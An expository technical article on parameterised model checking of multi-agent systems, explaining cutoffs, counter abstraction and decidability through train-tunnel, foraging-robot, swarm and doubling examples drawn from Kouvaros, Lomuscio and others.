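# Verifying multi-agent systems of any size by checking small ones

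## What it means to check a few agents and conclude about many

A multi-agent system is a collection of programs, called agents, that each choose their own actions while sharing an environment or exchanging messages. Examples include robot swarms, auctions, voting protocols and groups of AI assistants that divide a task among themselves. Parameterised verification is the field of computer science that aims to prove that a design for such a system behaves correctly with any number of agents. One common way to do this is to check a few small groups completely, then prove that larger groups cannot do anything new that affects the property being checked.

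Such arguments are needed because people can examine only a handful of agents closely but run many more. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time on the internal platform that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, uses most, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a summary of Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* of September 2026. The figure doesn't show how many of these agents interact, and a good share may work alone. Still, a group of even one in a hundred of them would have 300 members, already well beyond what a naive exhaustive check can handle.

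A successful check with a few agents does not by itself show that a property holds with more, because additional agents may interfere with the system in unpredictable ways and break the property (Kouvaros 2015, *Parameterised Verification for Multi-Agent Systems*). Checking every size separately is impossible because the number of agents has no upper limit. Computer scientists first encountered this problem in the 1980s, with network protocols and programs that share memory. From 2013, researchers extended the methods developed for those systems to multi-agent systems, where the properties of interest may also concern what an agent knows.

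### Templates, instances and properties

A template is the program that every agent of one kind runs, written as a finite set of states and the moves between them. In *Analyzing Guarded Protocols*, Jacobs and Sakr (2017) use a small template for access to shared data. It has five states: idle, trying to read, reading, trying to write, and writing. An agent may move from trying to read to reading only if no other agent is writing, and from trying to write to writing only if no other agent is reading or writing. We assume that an agent returns to idle when it finishes reading or writing.

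An instance is the system formed when a fixed number of agents run the template. Three agents running the read-write template form one instance, and four agents form another. The parameterised system is the infinite family of these instances, one for each number of agents. The parameterised model checking problem is to decide whether a property holds in every instance.

Properties come in two main kinds. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. For the read-write template Jacobs and Sakr give the following one, where w and r stand for writing and reading, i and j for two different agents, and G for "at every moment":

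∀ i ≠ j : G ( ¬(wᵢ ∧ wⱼ) ∧ ¬(wᵢ ∧ rⱼ) )

In words, no two agents ever write at once, and no agent reads while another writes. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. With F for "at some later moment", and tr and tw for the two trying states, their example is:

∀ i : G ( (trᵢ → F rᵢ) ∧ (twᵢ → F wᵢ) )

An example of liveness is that every agent that tries to read or write gets to do so. Liveness usually also requires an assumption about scheduling, because if the scheduler never gives an agent a turn, almost any guarantee for that agent fails.

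Both formulas are indexed properties, because they concern any one agent or any two and make sense at every size. The order of the words matters. "For each agent there is some course of events in which it writes" is an indexed property, and the read-write protocol satisfies it. "There is some course of events in which all agents write at once" concerns the whole group, and the protocol rules it out whenever there are two or more agents. Many of the theorems about small sizes cover only indexed properties.

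A group of agents can get stuck in more than one way. In a global deadlock, no agent can ever move again, as when two agents each hold one of two keys and wait for the other's. In a local deadlock, at least one agent can never move again while others carry on. The read-write protocol allows a local deadlock with three agents. If two readers take turns so that one always starts before the other stops, an agent trying to write waits forever. This can't happen with two agents, because a lone reader has to stop before it can start again, and the writer can go ahead when it stops. In a livelock, the agents keep moving forever but make no progress, as when two agents hand a token back and forth without either using it.

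### Exhaustive checking and testing

Model checking automatically examines every behaviour of one instance. To check a safety property, the tool starts from the group's initial state, computes every state the group can reach in one move, then every state reachable from those, and continues until it finds no new states. If it finds a bad state, it can return the sequence of moves that leads there. If it finds none, no behaviour of that instance, however unlikely, violates the property.

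Testing runs the system some number of times and observes the results. This only samples its possible behaviours, so a system that passes every test may still fail in ways the tests did not cover.

Exhaustive checking gets harder as the number of states grows. If each agent follows a template with 12 states, a group of n agents has up to 12ⁿ combinations of states, which passes 10¹⁵ at 14 agents. Kouvaros wrote in 2015 that the leading model checkers for multi-agent systems could handle around 10¹⁵ states and beyond. The number of combinations is a crude measure of difficulty, because many never occur and tools have ways to avoid visiting them one by one, but it does explain why people check small groups.

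### An error that needs 1,024 agents

A made-up template shows how far a small check can mislead. Each agent holds a number and starts at 1. When two agents holding the same number v meet, where v is a power of two from 1 to 512, one takes 2v and the other takes 0. An agent stops changing once it reaches 0 or 1,024, which is the error state. The possible numbers are 0 and the eleven powers of two from 1 to 1,024, so the template has 12 states. The safety property is that no agent ever holds 1,024.

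Four agents have 12⁴ = 20,736 combinations of states, but the group can reach only 23. These fall into four patterns: all four agents at 1; one at 2, one at 0 and two at 1; two at 2 and two at 0; one at 4 and three at 0. A model checker proves the property for four agents by checking it in all 23.

Visiting only the four patterns would work just as well, because it does not matter which agent holds which number. Counter abstraction describes a group this way, by how many agents are in each state rather than which agents are there. A coarser version records only "none", "one" or "at least two" for each state. A single finite model then covers all group sizes, but it also allows some false behaviours. In the doubling example, the coarse model starts with "at least two agents at 1", and two agents can leave that state while its label remains "at least two". The model therefore never runs out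 of ones, so 1,024 is reachable in it. A large enough group can reach 1,024, but a group of two cannot. Kouvaros calls a path of the abstract model spurious if it matches no concrete behaviour. Because of such paths, a failure in an abstract model does not by itself prove a failure in any real instance.

A meeting replaces two values of v with 2v and 0, so the sum of all the numbers never changes. With n agents, that sum is always n. Since no number is negative, an agent can hold 1,024 only if n is at least 1,024, which makes the error impossible with 1,023 agents.

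The error is possible with 1,024 agents. If the agents meet in pairs, 512 meetings turn the ones into 512 twos and 512 zeros, and 256 more turn the twos into 256 fours. After ten such rounds, or 1,023 meetings in all, one agent holds 1,024. Any extra agents can stand idle while this happens, so the error is also possible in every larger system.

With 1,024 agents, the system always reaches the error, provided that the agents keep meeting. Suppose that no agent has yet reached 1,024. If each positive number occurred at most once, the sum would be at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023, which is too small. So two agents must have the same positive number, and another productive meeting is possible. Each such meeting leaves one fewer agent with a positive number, so the process must end, and it can end only in the error. With 1,023 agents, the error can never occur. The same process ends with one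 agent on each of the numbers 1, 2, 4, …, 512 and the other 1,013 agents at 0. No agent can then move, so the system is in a global deadlock.

How much a small experiment reveals depends a good deal on what the experimenter records. Someone who tried this system with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents and recorded only whether the error occurred would see no errors and have no warning. If they also recorded the largest number that any agent could reach, they would see 8, 64 and 512, and might well become suspicious.

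Testing can miss the error even at full size. Suppose each step picks two of the 1,024 agents at random. Just before the end, two agents hold 512 and the other 1,022 hold 0. Only one of the 523,776 possible pairs produces the error, so the last meeting alone takes over half a million picks on average. A test that stops after 100,000 picks will miss the error in more than four runs out of five. A model checker follows every possible move, however unlikely, so it would find the error given enough time and memory.

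### Cutoffs

A cutoff is a size such that checking every instance up to it settles whether the property holds for all sizes. In the doubling example, 1,024 is a cutoff, but 1,023 is too small. Every group of 1 to 1,023 agents passes, so someone who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the property holds for all sizes, even if every check was done correctly.

Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues (2013), in *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems*, define the term for a whole class of templates and properties at once. A number c is a cutoff for the class if, for every template P and every property φ in it, these two statements are equivalent:

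- φ holds in all instances of P with at most c agents;
- φ holds in all instances of P.

Given a cutoff c, an algorithm can model-check each of the finitely many instances with at most c agents and answer "yes" if all pass and "no" otherwise. A problem is decidable if some algorithm always halts with the right answer, so the parameterised model checking problem is decidable for any class that has a cutoff, as long as the individual instances can be model-checked. Jacobs and Sakr define a cutoff slightly differently, requiring the result for the one instance of size c to match the results for the larger ones.

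"Holds" in these definitions means that no behaviour of the instance violates the property. A thousand clean test runs with c agents do not establish that. Someone who has only test runs at the small sizes has not met the theorem's condition, so they cannot use the theorem to draw conclusions about larger groups.

The doubling example also shows that any cutoff for templates whose agents meet in pairs has to depend on the template. If the numbers run up to 2ᵐ instead of 1,024, the template has m + 2 states and the error first appears with 2ᵐ agents. With 22 states, that is 1,048,576 agents. The cutoff may therefore grow much faster than the template's number of states.

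Kouvaros distinguishes two approaches to finding a cutoff. A static method computes one from the template and the property before any checking starts. This cutoff may be larger than necessary, but static methods can typically handle richer properties. A dynamic method checks the instance with n agents while trying to establish whether n is a cutoff, and moves on to n + 1 if it is not. This finds the smallest cutoff.

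For one fixed template and one fixed property, some cutoff always exists. If the property fails at some size, the first failing size is a cutoff. If it holds at every size, 1 is a cutoff. This does not help someone who does not yet know which case applies. No algorithm can compute a cutoff for every template and property, because such an algorithm would make the parameterised model checking problem decidable in general. That problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm always halts with the right answer, and Aminof and colleagues note that this is so even for finite-state agents that pass a two-valued token around a one-way ring.

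Infinitely many classes of properties can also each have a cutoff even if no general method finds them all. Aminof and colleagues fix a family of networks and sort properties by k, the number of agents a property refers to. In the systems they study, an agent cannot choose the direction in which it sends the token. For properties that concern single courses of events, these systems have a cutoff for each k. But for some families of networks, no single algorithm can decide for every k whether such a property holds in all the networks of the family.

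When no cutoff is available, a semi-decision procedure may still help. Such an algorithm always halts for one of the two possible answers but may run forever for the other. The simplest one model-checks the instances with 1, 2, 3 and more agents in turn and stops at the first violation. On the doubling template, it would stop at 1,024 agents if it had enough time and memory. It would run forever on the property that the agents are never all at 0, which is true at every size because the sum is never 0. However long it runs, the user cannot tell whether the property is true at every size or fails at one not yet checked. The procedure is sound, meaning that every answer it gives is correct, but incomplete, meaning that it does not always give an answer.

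Researchers get complete methods back by restricting how agents communicate, how the network connects them, or what a property may express, so that a cutoff exists and they can compute it.

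## Trains that share a tunnel, where two of each kind are enough

One workable restriction is to have agents interact through a shared resource that only one of them can use at a time. In the standard example, the train-gate-controller, trains run on separate circular tracks that all pass through the same tunnel. The tunnel has room for one train, and a controller operates the light at the entrance. The designer wants to verify that two trains are never in the tunnel at the same time, however many trains there are.

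In *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems* (2013), Kouvaros and Lomuscio showed that checking two trains is enough when all trains are of the same kind. In his 2015 thesis, Kouvaros allowed several kinds of agents and showed that checking two of each is enough for a line with priority and normal trains.

### The trains, the light and the property

Each train in the thesis version has four states: waiting, in the tunnel, away, and locked out. The light has three: red, green for priority trains, and green for normal trains. At the start, the light is green for priority trains, all the priority trains are waiting, and all the normal trains are locked out.

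The templates allow three kinds of move. A private move involves one train alone, such as when a train that is away approaches the tunnel and starts to wait. A shared move involves one train and the controller. When a train enters the tunnel, the light turns red, and when the train leaves, the light returns to the green for that kind of train. A joint move involves every train and the controller. The two joint moves switch the tunnel from one kind of train to the other, and priority trains get their priority only from the difference between the conditions for these moves. The switch to normal trains can happen only when the tunnel is empty and every priority train is away. The switch back requires only an empty tunnel, so it can happen while normal trains are waiting.

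The property is that whenever a train is in the tunnel, it knows that no other train is there. Write pᵢ for "priority train i is in the tunnel", nₖ for "normal train k is in the tunnel", and K for "knows that". In every course of events, the following must hold:

∀ i ≠ j, k ≠ l : G ( (pᵢ → Kᵢ(¬pⱼ ∧ ¬nₖ)) ∧ (nₖ → Kₖ(¬nₗ ∧ ¬pᵢ)) )

In these models, an agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every reachable state of the whole system where the agent's own state is the same as it is now. K therefore describes what an agent's own state rules out, and doesn't require a train to have beliefs. For the trains, K adds nothing to ordinary safety, because a train in the tunnel has only one possible state of its own. It knows that no other train is there exactly when no reachable state has two trains in the tunnel. Requiring an agent to know a fact is stronger than requiring the fact to be true when the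 agent's own state doesn't determine whether the fact holds, as with the foraging robots below.

The formula names two priority trains and two normal trains, so it makes sense only on a line with at least two of each. A line with a single priority train needs a separate formula that names fewer trains.

### How a matching controller becomes a lock

The proof depends on a condition called agent-environment simulation, which requires the environment (here, the controller) to be able to match every shared or joint move that a train can offer.

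Kouvaros assumes that each of these moves is possible in exactly one state of the controller. The train templates already have this form, since a priority train, for example, can enter only when the light is green for priority trains. A designer can bring any other template into this form by giving a move a different name for each controller state in which it occurs. The test then takes four steps, which the designer carries out for each kind of train:

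1. Pair the train's initial state with the controller's initial state.
2. For each pair, list every shared or joint move that the train can make, either at once or after some private moves.
3. Check that the controller can make the same move from its own state in the pair. If it cannot, the test fails.
4. Pair the two states that result from the move, and repeat until no new pairs appear.

For a priority train, the first pair is "waiting" with "green for priority trains". The only shared move is entering, which the controller can match and which leads to "in the tunnel" with "red". Leaving the tunnel leads to "away" with "green for priority trains". From there the train can approach and enter again, which the controller can match, or take part in the switch to normal trains. That switch leads to "locked out" with "green for normal trains", and the switch back leads to a pair already on the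 list. Normal trains pass the check in the same way.

A controller that passes this test behaves like a lock. In the version with one kind of train and two colours of light, suppose that train 1 has entered the tunnel and train 2 has not yet used the controller. Apart from private moves, train 2 is still in its initial state, whose partner in the list is "green", so any shared move it can make is one that the controller can make when the light is green. Each move is possible in only one controller state, so the light must be green when train 2 makes its move, which means that train 1 must have left by then.

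The same reasoning applies to train 2's later turns. When train 2 finishes a turn and another train takes over, the light is green, so train 2's state is again paired with "green". The controller therefore always returns to its initial state before a different train uses it. On the line with two kinds of train, the same holds between consecutive joint switches, except that the controller returns to the state it was in just after the earlier switch.

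A model checker can quickly test the condition that the result for every size depends on, using only an instance with one train and the controller. For each shared or joint move, it checks that whenever the train can make the move, the controller can make it too.

Some correct designs fail the test. Suppose the tunnel had room for two trains and the controller counted them. The controller would have one state for an empty tunnel and another for a tunnel with one train, and entering would be a different move in each. A waiting train could offer either move, but the controller could match only one at a time. The design would fail the test, and the method would give no answer, even if the controller never let a third train in. Kouvaros acknowledges this limitation. It makes some systems hard to model, including cache coherence protocols, which keep several copies of the same data consistent.

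Without the condition, there may be no cutoff, as a small template from Kouvaros and Lomuscio shows. Each agent starts in a state s and can travel to a state u and back many times, but each trip requires another agent to have first moved permanently from s to a state t. With c agents, once one agent has made c − 1 trips, all the others are in t and can never reach u, whereas with c + 1 agents, another one still can. So for every candidate cutoff c, there is a property that names only two agents, holds with c agents and fails with c + 1. Each of these properties has a cutoff, but no single cutoff works for all of them. The template fails the four-step test at the first pair, because the move to u is available to an agent in s but the environment cannot match it in its initial state.

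### Why a small line and a large one can imitate each other

On a line with 50 priority trains and 50 normal trains, the formula stands for 50 × 49 × 50 × 49 = 6,002,500 separate statements, one for each choice of trains. All trains of one kind run the same template from the same initial state, so if one of these statements holds, they all do. We therefore only need to check the statement about priority trains 1 and 2 and normal trains 1 and 2.

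The small line can imitate the large one for these four trains. When one of the four moves on the large line, its counterpart on the small line makes the same move. When any other train moves, the small line does nothing, so the two lights may differ. For example, if priority train 37 enters the tunnel, the light turns red on the large line but stays green on the small one. The imitation still works, because none of the four trains can make a shared move until train 37 has left, and by then the lights agree again. So if two trains could ever meet in the tunnel on the large line, two could also meet there on the small one. If a model checker finds no such meeting with two trains of each kind, there can be none with 50.

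The large line can also imitate the small one. While the trains make only private and shared moves, the 48 extra trains of each kind can stay where they are. The switch to normal trains is harder to imitate because every priority train must be away, and the extra ones may have been waiting since the start. Before the switch, each extra train therefore repeats the moves of train 1 of its kind until it reaches the same state. The extra trains can do this one at a time because the tunnel is empty at this point. Any violation with two trains of each kind can therefore also occur with 50, and if the check fails at the cutoff, it also fails at every larger size.

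In both directions, one line pauses while the other moves. The argument therefore works only for properties that ignore pauses, which rules out any formula that refers to the next step. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's earlier paper, *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), gives a second reason for this restriction. A formula with a next-step operator can be used to count the agents in the system, which makes the parameterised problem undecidable.

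The theorems also apply only to properties of all courses of events. They don't cover whether, for example, a particular normal train gets through in at least one course of events. The model always allows a step in which nothing happens, so a stuck line looks the same as an idle one, and deadlocks need separate treatment.

### Three classes of system and their cutoffs

Kouvaros defines three classes of system by the kinds of move their templates allow. In the table, mᵢ is the number of agents of kind i named in the property. Dᵢ is the set of states in which an agent of kind i can remain while helping an agent of another kind to move.

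| Class | Moves allowed besides private ones | Cutoff for kind i | Needs the lock condition? | Instances to check | Always gives an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMR | one agent with the environment; two agents of different kinds, one of which stays in its state | cᵢ = max(1, mᵢ + \|Dᵢ\|) | yes | the product of (cᵢ − mᵢ + 1) over all kinds | no |
| SGS | one agent with the environment; all agents together | cᵢ = max(1, mᵢ) | yes | 1 | no |
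| SFE | all agents of one kind together; all agents together | cᵢ = max(1, mᵢ) | no | 1 | yes |

The trains form an SGS system. The property refers to two trains of each kind, so the cutoff is (max(1, 2), max(1, 2)) = (2, 2), and checking that single instance is enough. The cutoff does not depend on the size of the template, so a template with a thousand states would have the same cutoff if it passed the lock test. Kouvaros's general search procedure, which also works outside these classes, finds a larger cutoff of (3, 3) for the same trains.

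In an SFE system, no agent can interact with the environment on its own. The thesis's example is a group of robots that advance together along a track. Robots of one type share a sensor whose reading may be off by one position, and they halt when it reads 3 or more. Robots of the other type have no sensor and halt when they receive a signal. The property to check is that a halted robot knows it is at position 2, 3 or 4. This property refers to one robot of each type, so the cutoff is (1, 1).

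An extra robot in this class can always copy an existing one without anything acting as a lock, because the only moves it can make by itself are private ones, which leave the environment unchanged. The method therefore works for every SFE template and every property of the permitted form, and the parameterised model checking problem is decidable for the class. However, agents must act in lock-step whenever they affect the environment. Kouvaros and Lomuscio used a similar model in the first of their 2013 papers, but in the second they called its restrictions severe. The trains do not fit this model because they enter the tunnel one by one.

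SMR systems allow agents of different kinds to interact in pairs, as long as one of the two stays in its state. The thesis illustrates this with robots that search for food. A robot can be resting in its nest, walking at random, moving towards food, or scanning an area. A food source can be either found or not yet found. The pairs interact in four ways:

- A robot observes a source that is not yet found and starts to move towards food. The source stays in its state.
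- A robot that is moving towards food reaches a source, which becomes found. The robot stays in its state.
- A robot deposits food from a source that is found, then rests. The source stays in its state.
- A robot that fails to reach a source starts to scan the area. The source stays in its state.

The property is that whenever a source is found, every robot knows that it is found. This refers to one robot and one source, but a system with only one of each could not imitate a large one. In a large system, robot 1 may be able to deposit food from source 8 while source 1 is not yet found. The small system needs another source in the "found" state to replace source 8. It therefore keeps one extra agent in each state in which an agent can help another to move. Since the helper stays in its state, it can help any number of times.

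Robots can help in one state, when they are moving towards food, and sources can help in both of their states. The cutoff is therefore (1 + 1, 1 + 2) = (2, 3), or two robots and three sources. Three moves put the helpers in place. Robot 2 leaves the nest, observes source 2, and then reaches source 3, which is possible because the templates don't tie a robot to the source it observed. Robot 2 is then moving towards food, source 2 is not yet found, and source 3 is found, while robot 1 and source 1 have not moved. The imitation argument applies only from this size upwards, so smaller sizes must be checked separately. Checking every size up to the cutoff means checking one or two robots with one, two or three sources, which makes 2 × 3 = 6 instances.

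Kouvaros reports that the property holds, but the printed templates do not support this. After the three moves just described, source 3 is found, but robot 1 is resting in its nest in the same state as at the start, when no source was found. By the definition of knowledge, robot 1 therefore does not know that source 3 is found. The tool may have checked a richer model, since it lists 648 reachable states at the cutoff, whereas two robots with four states each and three sources with two states each allow at most 4² × 2³ = 128 combinations. The discrepancy does not affect the cutoff calculated from the printed templates, which depends only on the moves they allow and the number of agents the property names.

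### What the theorem saves

Kouvaros implemented these procedures in MCMAS-P, an extension of the model checker MCMAS. For the line with two trains of each kind, the tool found 64 reachable states and recorded 0 seconds each for computing the cutoff and checking the property. Here too, the tool's model seems to contain extra detail, since the printed templates give only 16 reachable states, eight while the tunnel serves priority trains and eight while it serves normal ones.

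For comparison, Kouvaros and Lomuscio had run MCMAS directly on larger and larger lines in the version with one kind of train:

| Trains | Time for a direct check |
|---|---|
| 20 | 3 seconds |
| 40 | 128 seconds |
| 60 | 1,317 seconds |
| 80 | no result within an hour |

Using the cutoff took under 0.1 seconds in total, including both the lock test and the check of two trains. The direct approach runs out of time because, under the templates, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of trains, n. When the light is green, each train is either waiting or away, which gives 2ⁿ states. When it is red, any one train can be in the tunnel while each of the others is waiting or away, which adds n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ states. With 60 trains, the total is about 3.6 × 10¹⁹. MCMAS could still finish at that size because it does not visit the states one at a time.

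Unlike the direct checks, the check of two trains also shows whether the property holds for every larger number of trains. This depends on the theorem, so an error in its proof or in a template would undermine the result for all sizes.

### Trains that join or leave during a run

All these results assume that the number of trains stays fixed throughout a run. Suppose instead that a train can vanish while it is in the tunnel, for example because it loses its connection to the controller. Only the train in the tunnel can turn the light green again, so the light stays red and no other train can ever enter. With any fixed number of trains, the light is red only while a train is in the tunnel, but this property fails once a train vanishes there. A proof for every fixed number of agents therefore does not cover a system in which agents come and go.

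In *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues extended the theory to open systems, where agents may join at any moment and leave from any state. A joining agent starts in the initial state with a new identity. The number of agents that join in any one run is finite but has no upper limit.

Checking a property of an open system is undecidable in general. The proof shows that open systems can simulate lossy counter machines, which are simple programs that store whole numbers in counters whose values may drop at any time. Each agent stores one unit of some counter, and that unit disappears when the agent leaves. The environment acts as the program. An algorithm that could check every open system could therefore decide whether such a machine always halts, whatever state it starts from, which was already known to be impossible.

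The problem becomes decidable for what Kouvaros and colleagues call collective systems. In these systems, all agents act at the same time, and what happens to each one depends on which actions the group performs but not on how many agents perform them. If two of three agents perform action a and the third performs b, the outcome is the same as if 20 had performed a and 50 had performed b. Some robot swarms work this way, such as those where robots adopt the opinions of their neighbours. The tunnel doesn't work this way, because a controller that admits one train at a time has to distinguish one train entering from two.

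To check a collective system, the method turns it into one with a fixed number of agents. It adds two states to the template, one for an agent that has not yet joined and one for an agent that has left, so joining and leaving become ordinary moves. If seven agents take part in some run of the open system, possibly at different times, the new template has a matching run with seven agents present throughout. This is why each run must have a finite number of participants. An existing decision procedure for systems with a fixed but unknown number of agents then gives the answer.

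The trains belong to another class, called interleaved systems, in which only one action happens at a time. The problem remains undecidable for this class, so the method is a partial procedure. It adds the same two states to the template and applies the existing methods for a fixed number of agents. If these give no answer, it searches for a cutoff of the original template. That cutoff stays valid for the extended template if newcomers can do nothing until the next joint move and that move puts them in the same state as an agent already present. If this condition also fails, the procedure stops without an answer. Any answer it gives is correct.

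Kouvaros and colleagues tested both methods with a tool called MCMAS-OP. For a collective system of robots on a track of length four, it built a model with 1.49 million reachable states in 30 seconds and confirmed all three properties they had set. For open trains of one kind, it needed 45 states and a few thousandths of a second. It confirmed that two trains are never in the tunnel together, as expected, because a tunnel that never reopens cannot admit a second train.

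The tool also reported, as they expected, that a red light does not always turn green again. They attribute this to trains that leave the system while in the tunnel. But their printed example also allows a train to wait in the tunnel for ever, which keeps the light red even if no train leaves the system, so the failed check is weak evidence about departures. The template itself provides stronger evidence. A train that waits in the tunnel can still move on and free it, but once a train has vanished there, no later move by any train can turn the light green.

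## Robots that gather into a swarm, and a search that may never end

The quick cutoffs for trains and foraging robots depend on an environment that works like a lock. A swarm whose robots react to how many others are nearby has no such lock. For systems like this, Kouvaros developed a general procedure that can find a cutoff but may search forever. He tried it on the Alpha algorithm, a set of rules for keeping a group of wireless robots together.

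### How the Alpha algorithm loses a robot

The robots move across a grid at the same pace, one square per step, and each can detect others within a limited range. A robot is connected if at least α others are in range, where α is a threshold that the designer chooses. Each robot is in either forward mode or coherence mode, and after every step it follows one of four rules:

- In forward mode and connected, it keeps going straight.
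- In forward mode and not connected, it turns round and switches to coherence mode.
- In coherence mode and not connected, it keeps going straight.
- In coherence mode and connected, it turns left or right at random and switches to forward mode.

A robot that loses contact therefore heads back, and when it regains contact it sets off in a new direction.

In Kouvaros's test the grid has 5 × 5 squares and wraps around, so a robot that crosses the right edge reappears on the left. The range is one square. All robots start in the same square in forward mode, and each picks a direction at random. The property to check is that each robot knows it will be connected again and again:

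∀ v : Kᵥ G F conᵥ

Here conᵥ means "robot v is connected". This is a liveness property. A robot may lose its connection any number of times, as long as it always reconnects.

Three robots can violate the property, as Dixon and colleagues found in earlier work that Kouvaros cites. Suppose two go east and the third goes west. After one step the pair share a square, and the third robot is two squares away, out of range. The pair remain connected and carry on east. The third robot turns round and follows them, but it moves at the same speed, so it stays two squares behind and never regains contact.

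This run fits the rules if a robot needs only one other robot in range to be connected. It does not quite fit them as Kouvaros prints them, because he sets α to 2 and his encoding then requires two others. Under that rule, none of the three robots would be connected after the first step, so all three would turn round and meet again in the starting square.

With that threshold, we can work out every size by hand. The property fails for a lone robot because it has no other robot to connect to. It holds for two robots because they always lose contact at the same moment, then both turn round, retrace their last step and are in range again. With three or more robots, the property can fail because all but one can go east while the last one trails behind forever, and tests using only pairs would miss this.

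### One abstract system for all sizes

Kouvaros's procedure, which doesn't rely on anyone spotting the right run, begins by building a single finite system that represents systems of every size. This system tracks individually only the agents named in the property, which for the Alpha algorithm means one robot. For the rest, it records only which states of the template are occupied, which is a coarse form of counter abstraction.

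In the example of the priority trains from the tunnel, suppose the property names one train. At the start, the abstract system records that this train is waiting, that the others occupy the set {waiting}, and that the light is green. When one of the others enters the tunnel, the set becomes {waiting, in the tunnel} if any of the others are still waiting, and {in the tunnel} if none are. The abstract system allows both moves because it does not record how many trains were waiting.

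A template with s states has 2ˢ − 1 non-empty sets of states, so the abstract system is finite but can be very large. The abstract system has a matching move for every move in an instance. So if no abstract behaviour violates the property, no instance does either, and the procedure can stop and report that the property holds at every size.

A failure in the abstract system does not prove that a real system fails, because it may come from spurious behaviour. In the tunnel example, the other trains can reach the set {waiting, away}. A waiting train can then enter the tunnel and leave it, which returns the set to {waiting, away}. The abstract system can repeat this loop forever without any train going from "away" back to "waiting". On a real line with n trains, the loop can repeat at most n times before no waiting trains are left.

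Counting up to "at least two" in each state does not remove the problem. In the doubling example, the abstract system still had an endless supply of ones.

### Looking for an instance that can imitate the abstract system

When the property fails in the abstract system, the procedure tries larger and larger instances until it finds one that can imitate the abstract system. The instance has to meet two conditions:

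- Whenever the abstract system can reach a point where a named agent makes some move, the instance can reach a matching point where the same agent makes the same move.
- Before every joint move, any agent can get into position for it, using only private moves and moves with the environment that leave the environment as it was.

If an instance with c agents meets both conditions, c is a cutoff. The abstract system can imitate any larger instance, and the instance with c agents can imitate the abstract system, so the instance with c agents can imitate any larger one. A larger instance can also imitate the instance with c agents. Its extra agents can stand idle until the next joint move and then get into position one at a time, so it can imitate the abstract system, which can imitate the instance with c agents. As with the trains, the property cannot refer to the next step.

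Although Kouvaros does not say so, this proof implies that finding a cutoff always confirms that the property's failure is real. The search begins only after the property has failed in the abstract system, and an instance that can imitate the abstract system can also reproduce that failure. The procedure can therefore show that the property holds only by checking the abstract system itself.

The Alpha algorithm went through both stages. In Kouvaros's model, the environment counts the robots in each square, so the model fails the lock test for the same reason as a tunnel with room for two trains. The property failed in the abstract system. The search then found that three robots could imitate that system, and the property failed with three robots too. Since 3 is a cutoff, the property also fails in every larger swarm. This agrees with the argument by hand, although it is unclear which threshold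 the tool used because of the mismatch over α.

The run took 532 seconds, including 507 to find the cutoff. The instance with three robots had 177,243 reachable states. The trains needed no such search because the lock condition gives a formula for their cutoff.

The same procedure was much faster for MSI, MESI and MOESI, three of the cache-coherence protocols that are hard to model with a lock. It checked that a cache holding a modified copy of the shared data always knows that every other cache's copy is invalid. Each abstract system satisfied this property, so the procedure needed no cutoff. The three systems had 108, 173 and 216 reachable states, and the checks took 1, 2 and 6 seconds.

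The search can run forever, as it does for the earlier template in which each trip from s to u uses up another agent, which moves permanently to t. At every size the trips eventually run out, so no agent travels back and forth forever. But in the abstract system the supply of agents in s never runs out, and the property fails. The procedure then keeps looking for an instance that can reproduce the endless trips, and never stops because no such instance exists.

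The procedure is therefore sound but incomplete, and no complete one can exist for this class of systems. If a user stops the search early, the failure in the abstract system may be real or spurious. The user can still model-check individual instances. Any violation found this way is real, but it shows a failure only at that size.

### When all robots act at once

The search always ends for the collective systems described earlier, where the number of agents performing an action makes no difference. Kouvaros illustrates this with the Beta algorithm, another set of rules for keeping robots together. A robot has lost a neighbour if that neighbour was in range one step ago and no longer is. In the encoded version, the robot turns round if none of its current neighbours can detect the lost one. Otherwise, it turns left or right at random if more of the squares around it are occupied than before,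 and goes straight on if not.

The property is that every robot knows it will eventually be connected to every other robot, directly or through a chain of neighbours, and stay connected forever. The formula nests its temporal operators two deep ("eventually" and then "forever"), and the truth of a formula of limited depth does not depend on whether a loop is repeated a few times or many times. The procedure can therefore cut off each loop in the abstract system after a fixed number of repetitions, here three. What remains is finite, so a finite number of robots can reproduce it. Kouvaros gives 16 as the cutoff and concludes that the property fails with 16 robots and in every larger swarm.

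He worked through this example in theory and reports no run of a model checker on 16 robots. But the encoded rules allow a simple check. Suppose some of the robots start north and the rest start south. After one step the two groups lose contact, so both turn round and meet in the starting square. Each robot counts occupied squares, not robots, so its count does not rise when the groups meet. The groups then pass through each other, lose contact again, and repeat the cycle forever. The property therefore fails for every swarm of two or more robots.

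### Searching backwards from the unwanted states

One method checks safety properties for all sizes without looking for a cutoff. Felli, Gianola and Montali (2020), in *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, start from the states that should never occur and work backwards. They describe sets of states with logical formulas and use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula can be true given background facts about the data in it. Each variable of the template becomes an array of any length, with one cell per agent.

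The search repeats four steps:

1. Take the formula for the unwanted states.
2. Test whether it describes any state that the search has not covered before. If not, answer "safe".
3. Test whether it includes an initial state. If so, answer "unsafe".
4. Add these states to the ones already covered, compute the formula for all states that lead to them in one step, and go back to step 2 with that formula.

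In Felli and colleagues' example, an unknown number of robots attack a position defended by a cannon. A robot must first reach waypoint A or waypoint B and then the target, and snow may block any of the paths. The cannon can direct a pulse at one waypoint, which stops robots from moving there, and it can fire at robots that have already arrived. A state is unwanted if any robot is at the target.

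One move earlier, that robot must have been at a waypoint with a clear path ahead. One robot move before that, it must have been at the start, with a clear path to the waypoint and no pulse in the way. The formulas for this run need to mention only one robot, however many others there are, so a single search can cover every size.

The model checker returned "unsafe" after 2.7 seconds. In the run it found, the cannon directs its pulse at B while a robot moves to A. The cannon then switches the pulse to A, and the robot goes on to the target. The cannon never fires. The cannon could act arbitrarily in the model, so this result shows only that a badly operated cannon can lose.

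Felli and colleagues also discuss a better plan, which is to keep the pulse on A and fire at B whenever robots arrive there. Whether this works depends on how the agents take part in shared actions. In what they call a concurrent system, every agent that can take part must, so a shot destroys every robot at the waypoint and the plan succeeds. In an interleaved system, some agents may not take part, so a shot may miss some robots. If two robots move to B together, one may get through.

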